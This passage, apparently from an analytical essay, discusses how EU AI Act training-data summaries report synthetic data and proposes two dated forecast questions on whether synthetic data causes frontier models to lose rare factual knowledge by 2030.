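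The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers state whether they generated synthetic data for training, or had someone else do so, and which models produced it, but they don't have to give the synthetic share. They only have to select a broad range for the total amount of text, and the highest range is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so developers could give identical answers for a model trained on 5% synthetic text and one trained on 60%.

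The names of the generators are the most useful part of the summaries. With enough summaries, researchers could draw the kind of map that Wu and colleagues analysed, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it, and see whether many developers depend on the same few sources. But the map would miss chatbot text that crawlers pick up from the web, since developers didn't commission it and may not know it is there.

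The summaries would be far more informative if they included synthetic tokens as a share of all tokens at each stage of training, and how much of the synthetic text had a human source or passed a check. *K2-Horizon* and Nvidia's reports show that developers can provide much of this. But Nvidia has stopped publishing the overall percentage it once gave for alignment data, so forecasters can't count on voluntary reports to continue.

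### A forecast question with a date

The exam on rare facts could become a pair of forecast questions about level B.

1. Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek show a growing loss of rare knowledge by 31 March 2030?
2. If so, did synthetic data cause at least half of the loss in at least two of these companies' models?

For the first question, an independent group tests each company's most capable publicly available model on 31 March 2027, 30 September 2028 and 31 March 2030. It uses the same 4,000 private questions each time, with web search switched off, and counts refusals as wrong. A company shows a growing loss if its score falls by at least 3 percentage points between each test and the next. A fall of that size is well outside the typical chance error of 1.1 points, and requiring two falls excludes a company that lost some knowledge once and then stayed level. If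 the group can no longer test a company's models, that company counts as showing no loss.

People will dispute the cause of any fall, so the second question needs a rule that everyone accepts in advance. A panel of three researchers, chosen before the first exam, considers only matched training runs published by 31 March 2031. The models must have at least 7 billion parameters, train on at least a trillion tokens and differ only in their share of synthetic data. Each run must also have been repeated with two other random seeds. The panel uses these runs to find how far the score on rare facts drops at the company's synthetic share, then compares that drop with the company's actual fall. If a company has not disclosed its share, the panel uses 45%, roughly that of K2-Horizon. If nobody publishes suitable runs, the second question is void and only the first counts.

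Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the answer to the first question is yes and, if it is, a 40% chance that the answer to the second is also yes. That implies a 6% chance of a growing loss caused mainly by synthetic data. Someone who believes synthetic text does real harm but larger models will make up for it should give the first question a low probability and the second a high one.
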